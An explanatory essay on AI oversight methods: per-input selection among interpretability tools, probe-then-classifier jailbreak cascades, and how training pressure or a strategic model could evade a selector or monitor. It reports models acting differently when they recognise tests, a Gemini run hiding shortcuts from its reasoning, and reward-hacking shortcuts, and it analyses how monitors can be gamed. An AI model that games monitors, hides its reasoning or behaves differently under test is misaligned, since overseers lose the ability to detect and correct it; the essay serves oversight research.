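| Tool | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 4.6% | 5.5% | −0.9 points |
| NLA | 5.5% | 7.7% | −2.2 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | 4.3% | 6.3% | −2.0 points |

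With the transcript alone, which was the best single method here, Opus was right on about 73.5% of claims. A perfect selector that used the NLA only where it corrected an error would be right on about 79%, so using the NLA selectively could add at most about 5.5 points.

Some of that gap is chance, because picking the winner for each input always overstates the gain. Suppose Opus were in effect tossing a coin on 22% of the claims. One transcript-only run would be right on half of those claims, but at least one of two identical runs would be right on three quarters. Choosing the better run for each claim would then also appear to gain 5.5 points, even though neither run used a tool. That much guessing is plausible. In the test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, the transcript-only predictor gave a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for 65% of the claims, although an unsure predictor may still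 give the same answer each time.

Choosing a tool for each input brings a real gain only if some sign, visible in advance, indicates that the tool will help. The NLA raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. This difference can't guide the choice, because whether the edit has an effect is what the predictor has to predict.

The direction of the change is more promising. When the NLA text moved Opus towards predicting an effect, the new answer was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with a little over a third when it moved Opus towards predicting no effect. A selector that accepted only changes towards an effect would correct about 20 answers and introduce about 10 errors, a gain of 0.8 points. That rule was chosen after seeing the results and rests on about 30 claims, so it may well fail on new ones. It also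 requires running the predictor twice per claim.

The study's individual cases are less encouraging. In one, Gemma misread a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated that phrase at every token of the explanation, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association. In another, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly concerned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, but Gemma had copied a default value from a different tool's settings. Nothing about the repetition shows that the theme was informative in the first case but misleading in the second.

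An omission from the NLA's descriptions is just as ambiguous. When Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot, the descriptions didn't mention that limitation. The predictor correctly predicted that a reminder about what chatbots do would change nothing. When Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a star's gift to "the crew" into a story about charity, the descriptions didn't identify "crew" as the trigger either, but the predictor was wrong to predict that changing the word would have no effect.

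A proper test would run every condition at least twice per claim to allow held-out rescoring. It would train the selector only on information available before the answer, such as the transcript-only probability or the kind of edit. Up to four claims come from the same investigation, so the test should hold out whole investigations, and preferably a whole audited model. The selector would have to beat both the transcript-only predictor and a second transcript-only run that uses as much compute as the tool.

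Nobody appears to have published such an analysis, but the CHIVE researchers checked a simple version using Qwen3-8B with written reasoning. When they looked only at the claims where the transcript-only predictor was unsure, the tools still gave no improvement. This is evidence against a selector that calls a tool whenever the predictor is unsure.

A shortage of labels is no longer a good reason not to train a selector. Algorithm-selection theory suggests that a small selector needs about 4,000 scored inputs. CHIVE produced 1,294 filtered Gemma claims for roughly $3,300, so 4,000 would cost about $10,000, plus the fees for running the tools and the predictor. Claims from the same investigation aren't independent, so the real cost would be somewhat higher. The researchers have also released their code and datasets.

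### A proxy for questions nobody can check

Anyone who can query the audited model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by running the edited prompt. The researchers accept this and argue that it is largely unavoidable. Interpretability tools matter most for questions that no other method can check, such as whether a model silently suspected a test, so nobody can score a tool on those questions. The researchers argue that the best available substitute is a question of the same form with a known answer, which asks why a given unusual behaviour happened. Overseers have some reason to trust a tool on the harder questions if it does well on the substitute, and a reason to worry if it fails.

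The argument depends on how much the two kinds of question overlap. CHIVE's causes are features of the prompt, such as a parameter's name. An unspoken suspicion is a state of the model, and it may not correspond to any single edit to the prompt. An NLA could therefore be bad at linking prompt features to behaviours and still identify the suspicion correctly. It could also be good at linking them and fail to identify the suspicion, which would be more dangerous.

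The highest score a tool could reach on CHIVE is also unknown, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The null result could therefore mean either that the activations lack the information or that the tools fail to extract it. The study also covers only tools that read activations, which leaves out gradient-based attribution, the most useful white-box method in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

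Some researchers defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses, which people can then test by other means. CHIVE mainly measures the ability to judge hypotheses already proposed, but its researchers respond to this defence with a small experiment. They used four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which an NLA had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In the case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's wrong result, both models guessed the published cause first in all ten attempts.

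Four cases is a small sample, and someone who knows the cause may hint at it when describing the behaviour. But if frontier models can usually guess the cause, overseers mainly need help deciding which guess is right, and the three tools did not help with that.

### Staged monitoring

AI companies already choose a monitor for each input when they check conversations for misuse on a very large scale. A monitor that takes little computation checks everything and passes doubtful cases to one that takes more.

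Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

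final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or roughly one for every 110 exchanges the probe escalated. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, an alarm at this stage leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

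Almost all of the reduction in compute comes from the probe. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small language model that served as the first stage of Anthropic's previous cascade used about a third of a unit. It escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. A probe reuses activations that the audited model has already computed, so it adds almost nothing. When it escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

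| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. It counted as serious here if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The last three rows are based on two, five and one serious jailbreaks respectively, so the differences in robustness among them could easily be due to chance, but the drop in computation is much too large for that.

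*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt. Prompts that score at or below a threshold τ₁ count as harmless, those at or above a second threshold τ₂ count as harmful, and only those in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash for every prompt, though the error bars are wide. A cascade that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute also beat Flash alone. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

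*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a similar rule, which forwards a fixed share of cases, those where the probe is least certain, to a second monitor. The combination beat either monitor alone at a range of computing budgets, even when the second monitor was weaker than the probe. In OpenAI's version, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology, and a more thorough check runs only if it does.

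A cascade is a selector in which the probe's score determines how much computation each exchange gets. Both stages classify the exchange as harmful or harmless, and developers can label training examples for that task. Neither stage explains why the model responded as it did, and the probe's score doesn't indicate which method would explain it more accurately. The success of cascades therefore shows that per-input rules can work in production when the labels are good, but an overseer choosing among explanations can't assume it will have good labels.

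The reason the two stages work well together is more relevant to explanations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's blocked more attacks than either did alone, and equal weights were close to the best. Similarly, for Shapley values, a fitted average of two estimates did better than switching between them. Averaging in both cases depends on having two estimates of the same quantity.

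Cascades also have a weakness that any gate for explanations would share, because the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. If a probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges, the cascade can catch at most 95% of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that humour in a prompt can lower the probe's score on serious content. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones unless the design changes, and that their own improvements did little against attackers who adapt. An overseer who runs an NLA on suspicious exchanges should therefore also run it on a random sample of the others to find out what the gate misses.

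Researchers are now applying probes to agents, whose transcripts are much longer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with language model classifiers on 6,282 agent transcripts from a corpus that includes deployment data. About 21% of the scored passages in that test set are harmful. Ordinary traffic contains far less misuse, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

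### How far laboratories rely on these tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. The team now favours work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, including tools that catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment. Lindsey writes that white-box monitoring urgently needs to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed. CHIVE's results support the call for evaluation. But an NLA that seldom states a cause can still raise a suspicion to check with another method, which is how Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

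Lindsey expects the need for such tools to grow, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the transcript may stop being the single best method, and a selector trained on today's models would then rely on it too much. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many techniques as "poorly understood".

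Given this kind of uncertainty, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for trying simple methods first and checking them on concrete tasks with objective results. The main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the written account by Nanda's team. The correction was partial, so the true rate remains unknown, but a very simple method had exposed a failure in the tests.

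Nanda also reported that in the team's 2024 work, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but linear probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. An overseer can apply this as a fixed rule based on the question, without a learned selector. The pattern also fits the CHIVE result, since every claim there names the suspected cause in advance, and Nanda would expect a sparse autoencoder to be the wrong choice in that case.

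Nanda's team explores an open-ended idea for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to test whether it has produced anything true and useful. CHIVE's released claims could provide that task for a selector, with the transcript-only predictor as the baseline.

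## When the audited model can influence the selection

In every test described so far, the audited model stayed the same while researchers compared ways of explaining it. In practice, developers keep training their models, sometimes on the problems that overseers find. A selector that used to work may fail after this training.

The failure can come from an ordinary shift in inputs, such as an influx of users who want help with contracts instead of code. Such a shift is unrelated to the selector, and retraining the selector on recent inputs should help. The failure can also come from training pressure, when updates to the model happen to favour outputs on which the selector picks a method that misses the problem. This can happen even if the model has no information about the selector. Finally, the model may deliberately use information about how people oversee it to avoid detection.

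The evidence is strongest for ordinary shift, which made Perifanis and colleagues' router perform worse than the best single model. Evidence of training pressure comes from a few experiments with small models or small training runs, none of which involved a selector. Researchers have found that language models can conceal some things from monitors under some conditions, but nobody appears to have tested this against a selector of explanation methods, so that risk is still an inference.

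### Features, labels and feedback

The audited model produces most of what a selector can use to judge a case, including the length of the written reasoning, the confidence of the answer and the activations. Suppose a selector relies on the written reasoning when it is longer than 500 words and runs an activation oracle otherwise. If developers train the model to reason more briefly, the selector will run the oracle more often, even if the oracle is no better on those answers. An overseer can at least notice this, because the mix of chosen methods changes.

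The audited model's influence on the labels is harder to notice. With counterfactual simulatability, for instance, the model's answers determine which explanation counts as faithful. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's alignment tests, the selector learns which methods explain the model's test behaviour. Labels also go out of date as training continues.

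Feedback is the most powerful of these routes because it repeats. It occurs when developers use the overseer's verdicts as a training signal, for instance by penalising outputs that an explanation has exposed as cheating. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are honest, 12% take a shortcut that the chosen explanation reveals, and 8% take one that it misses. If an update halves the share of revealed shortcuts to 6% and the other responses grow in proportion, missed shortcuts rise to 8.5%. The model now cheats less overall (14.5% of the time instead of 20%), but the explanation reveals only 41% of the cheating, down from 60%. Another update like this would reduce that to 25%.

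Real training may go better than this, because a model that learns not to take one kind of shortcut may also take fewer of the other kind. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a similar distinction in research on how people respond to classifiers, contrasting early work, in which people only game the classifier, with later models in which they can genuinely improve. An overseer needs to test empirically whether feedback produces gaming or improvement, using a different method from the one that supplied the feedback.

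### Training pressure without strategy

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for how training changes a trait that nobody rewarded. Let s be a response's score on the trait, T the average of s over the model's responses, and ω the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. If each response keeps its score, the change in the average is

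ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is the selection term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it are also the ones training makes more likely, for whatever reason. In the example above, s is 1 for a missed shortcut and 0 otherwise, and ω is 0.5 for revealed shortcuts and about 1.07 for everything else. Their covariance is about 0.005, which is the rise from 8% to 8.5%.

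Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. Although the reward depended only on correctness, the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. The formula closely tracked this change.

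A white-box tool's score for a text can also change after a model update, because the same text can produce different activations. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on activations by training only the layers above the one they read.

An overseer could use the formula as an early warning by checking whether each update makes missed problems more likely. But the overseer would need planted cases or another method to know which responses contain a missed problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

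The clearest example of pressure on an oversight method comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

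The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google also reports, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which makes an ordinary shift in inputs an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't distinguish training pressure from strategy, but the model could have produced this result without a plan.

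The model's reasoning mentioned 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run but only 64% at the end. The run did not include a selector, but suppose it had, along with another method that revealed 75% of the shortcuts throughout. A selector trained on labels from the start of the run would have learned to rely on the reasoning, and would still have relied on it at the end, when the other method was 11 points better.

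### Agreement produced by training

Overseers tend to trust an explanation more when a different method supports it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, showed that developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. They added a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between the plain-gradient and integrated-gradients attributions of the same prediction. A parameter λ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy.

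They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets. On housing data, the two methods ordered 87% of feature pairs the same way after normal training and 96% after training for agreement. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On another dataset, the reported accuracy loss was less than two percentage points.

Agreement between methods depends partly on how developers trained the model, so agreement alone can't prove that the explanations are faithful. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

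The researchers found some evidence that training for agreement didn't make the explanations worse. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often an explanation ranked one among the five most important. For LIME on electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on banking data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%. The networks also became closer to linear, so their behaviour may have become easier to explain. However, this doesn't fully explain the increase in agreement, because another way of making the networks more linear hardly improved it.

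The random-feature test catches explanations that cite something irrelevant. It can't show whether they rank the relevant features correctly, and overseers of language models usually worry that an explanation omits a relevant cause. These networks had six or seven input features, and their training objective included the explanations directly, so the result shows what training can do but doesn't establish that ordinary language model training does the same.

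### Strategic classification

For deliberate strategy there is a well-developed theory, although it was written with people in mind. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each case +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The Contestant starts with features x and can present different features y at a cost c(x, y), so the best move is the y that maximises

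f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to the Contestant, so it changes its features only if the penalty for changing them is less than 2. The Jury wants labels that are correct for the original features x.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a place at the school is worth slightly more to each family than the price of 40 books, and the school wants families that had at least 100 to begin with. It can require 140, because families with 100 will buy 40 more but families with 99 won't buy 41. This selects the right families, but those that started with 100 to 139 books have to buy books they don't want. They found efficient ways to learn such classifiers when costs have a simple structure, as in this example. For general costs, even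 approximating the best classifier is NP-hard.

In oversight, the selector takes the place of the classifier, and "acceptance" means being assigned an explanation method that misses the problem. The Contestant could be a model acting on information it has, but training can fill the same role without any intention, because it also searches for outputs that score well. The theory assumes that the Jury knows the penalty the Contestant incurs for each change. Nobody has measured how much performance a language model would lose, or how much extra training it would need, to change the features a selector reads.

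Keeping the selector secret offers little protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. A model in training may receive feedback from thousands of decisions.

### A detection game

Suppose an overseer has two explanation methods. Each detects a problem with probability 0.8, or 0.1 if the model has adapted to that method. Each also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs, and the two methods' errors are independent. The table gives the probability of detecting a problem. When the choice is fixed, "one method" in the table means the method in use.

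| Policy | No adaptation | Adapted to one method | Adapted to both | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fixed choice | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Run both | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 2% |

The random choice gives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.45 because half of the time the overseer uses the method that still works. Running both fails only if both methods miss, so it gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82.

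A learned selector's detection rate depends on whether the audited model can influence which method the selector picks. If the model's outputs can change the selector's input features enough to make it pick the method the model has adapted to, detection falls to 0.10, as with a known fixed choice. If the model can't affect the features, and the selector uses each method on half of the inputs, detection averages 0.45 without any randomness. You can't tell which case applies from the selector's accuracy on ordinary test data.

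False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because problems are rare. Among 10,000 outputs with 10 problems, running both methods instead of one adds about 100 false alarms. It also detects 1.6 more problems on average if the model hasn't adapted, or 7.2 more if it has adapted to the method in use.

Research on inspection games examines how detection affects the decision to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the study of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither side can settle on a fixed choice and why both randomise in equilibrium. If the inspector never inspects, the other side benefits from breaking the rule. If the inspector always inspects, the other side doesn't benefit, but then inspecting is wasted effort.

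An inspector who can commit to a plan in advance does better. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who announces random inspections and verifiably carries them out can induce the other side to comply for as long as inspections remain. Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. If an undetected violation gains g and a detected one loses f, the violator expects a net gain when (1 − p)g > pf, where p is the probability of detection. Deterrence therefore requires a loss of nine times the gain at p = 0.1, about 1.2 times at p = 0.45, and about 0.22 times at p = 0.82.

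That calculation applies only to a model that weighs the consequences of being caught. Training pressure comes from penalties the model received, so announcing a policy wouldn't change it.

### Randomising and running everything

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) tested choosing between two decision trees at random for each decision, using data about credit risk, card fraud and house prices. Simulated applicants knew both trees but not which one would be used. Compared with the best single tree, the pair raised accuracy under gaming by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points on the three datasets.

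The mixture works in three ways. An applicant who can game either tree but not both has to pick one, and succeeds only half the time. An applicant for whom gaming costs 1.5 would do it for certain acceptance, which is worth 2, but not for a half chance, which is worth 1. An applicant whom one tree already accepts may decide not to game the other. These effects depend on a moderate cost of gaming, because nobody does it when the cost is very high and everyone can satisfy both trees when it is very low. Geary and Gouk also found that the trees must be accurate and open to gaming in different ways, and that using more than two brought little further benefit.

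Their results also support the doubts about secrecy. On the fraud data, a single concealed tree at first did at least as well as the published pair, but it did worse once applicants had pooled 100 reports of its decisions. The pair kept its advantage because past decisions don't reveal the next random draw.

Randomising can reduce detection when the model hasn't adapted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that without manipulation, a randomised classifier has no accuracy advantage over a fixed one, and is less accurate when the methods differ in quality. Suppose method A detects 80% of problems and method B 60%, and adaptation cuts either to 10%. The mix with the highest guaranteed detection rate uses A only five times in twelve, because adaptation reduces A's detection rate more than B's. This mix detects 39% of problems if the model adapts to one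 method and 68% if it adapts to neither, which is 12 points below always using A. In this example, the overseer should randomise only if there is more than about a 29% chance that the model has adapted.

The defence weakens further if developers train on the verdicts of a randomly chosen method, because both methods influence training over many updates and the model could adapt to both. Hiding the random choice isn't always best, either. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) found that a learner that keeps updating its classifier can do better by revealing each choice before people respond. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) continues this line of work.

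Running every method removes the need to choose, and it does better in the detection game at every level of adaptation. But it takes more computing power, and with five methods the false alarm rate would reach 4.9%. Someone also has to read the results, and extra tool output can mislead the reader, as the NLA did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reasonable compromise, as with cascades, is to run every method on a small random sample of outputs and investigate the cases where the methods disagree.

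### Methods kept out of training

The Gemini accident is a good argument for keeping some methods out of training. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the value of reading a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

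The drawback of reserving a method is that developers can't directly train away the problems it finds. They can investigate the cause and change the training data or the reward, but that takes longer and may still carry some information from the method into training.

Choosing among finished models also favors those whose problems the audit misses. Suppose developers train a model, audit it with the reserved method, and start again whenever the model fails. If every attempt has the same problem and the method catches it 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts passes (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reserved method is therefore most trustworthy when developers use it rarely, and the overseer should record how many models it rejected before one passed. Similarly, developers who keep retraining a model until the selector's chosen explanations look clean are slowly training against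 the selector.

Reserved methods may also become less useful even when no training targets them directly. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess, white-box tools became slightly less helpful than plain chat on some of the models, although nobody had trained against those tools.

### Features that are costly to change

Hardt and colleagues' theory suggests that a selector should read features that are hard to alter. They illustrate this with spam. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malware would defeat the message's purpose. For a language model, comparable features include the user's original prompt and records kept by outside systems, such as which files an agent deleted or which packages it published. An agent can describe a deletion however it likes, but it can't easily delete the file without leaving a record in a log it can't access.

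These features may not help much in predicting which explanation method will be faithful. A log may show that a case is serious, which helps in deciding how much effort to spend on it, but whether an NLA or the written reasoning explains the case better may depend on what happened inside the model. A selector restricted to these features may therefore be unable to close the whole gap between always using the single best method and choosing the best method for each input.

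Activations look harder to control than text, but they change when developers train the layers that produce them. Leaving the lower layers untrained, as Soubki and colleagues do, would keep what a tool reads from them fixed for a given text. It would also limit what training can improve, and the model could still produce different text. Mikriukov and colleagues' attacks targeted predictions, so they didn't settle whether an uncertainty gate still works on inputs designed to fool the gate itself.

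Gaming can also become easier or harder over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies classifiers whose current criteria affect how hard they will be to game later, with university admissions as its example. After each major round of training, an overseer would therefore need to retest how easily the model's outputs can change the selector's features.

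### Abstaining on disagreement

An overseer who runs both methods could send a person every case where they disagree. In the detection game, the methods disagree on 32% of real problems when the model has adapted to neither. If it has adapted to one, they disagree on 74%, so the person gets most of the problems that the weakened method missed. If it has adapted to both, they disagree on 18% and both miss the same 81%. A fall in disagreement can therefore mean that both methods work well or that both have stopped working.

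An overseer would not notice these changes in ordinary traffic either. Among 10,000 outputs with 10 problems, the methods disagree on about 200 harmless outputs, and on 3, 7 or 2 of the problems depending on how far the model has adapted. To detect the changes, the overseer would need a set of known problems, such as planted behaviours, and would have to rerun both methods on them regularly. The main drawback of abstaining is that a person has to look at each of the roughly 200 harmless outputs. The experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that training can raise agreement even between methods that were not used in it, which is another reason for caution.

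### When variety makes the selector stronger

A serious counterargument is that a selector over varied methods is harder to evade than a single method. A model that developers train against one method only has to satisfy that method, while a selector might apply any of them. If the selector picks at random from five equally good methods, a model that has adapted to one of them still has a 0.66 probability of being detected, compared with 0.45 for two methods and 0.10 for one. If satisfying all five without fixing the problem is harder than fixing it, training is more likely to produce real improvement.

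This holds only if the methods fail for different reasons. There is some evidence that methods of different types do. For example, the probe and classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade were complementary. Five tools that read the same layer, or five explanations that go to the same judge model, may share a weakness, in which case a model that adapts to one could adapt to all of them. Geary and Gouk's finding that a third or fourth tree added little is another reason to check how methods fail instead of counting them.

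Choosing a method for each input also requires that the audited model can't influence the choice. When every method is run, the model has to get past all of them, but a selector applies only one to each output. If the model can influence which one, adding methods makes oversight worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a method that misses the problem.

Researchers could test the argument on a small model with a planted tendency to take shortcuts. They would train one copy against a single method, another against a random choice of method and a third against a learned selector, with a control copy that receives no verdicts. They would then count the remaining shortcuts using the known answers rather than any method used in training. If the copy trained against the selector took the fewest shortcuts, varying the method would have helped. If it took as many as the control but the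 selector found fewer of them, training would have adapted the model to the selector.
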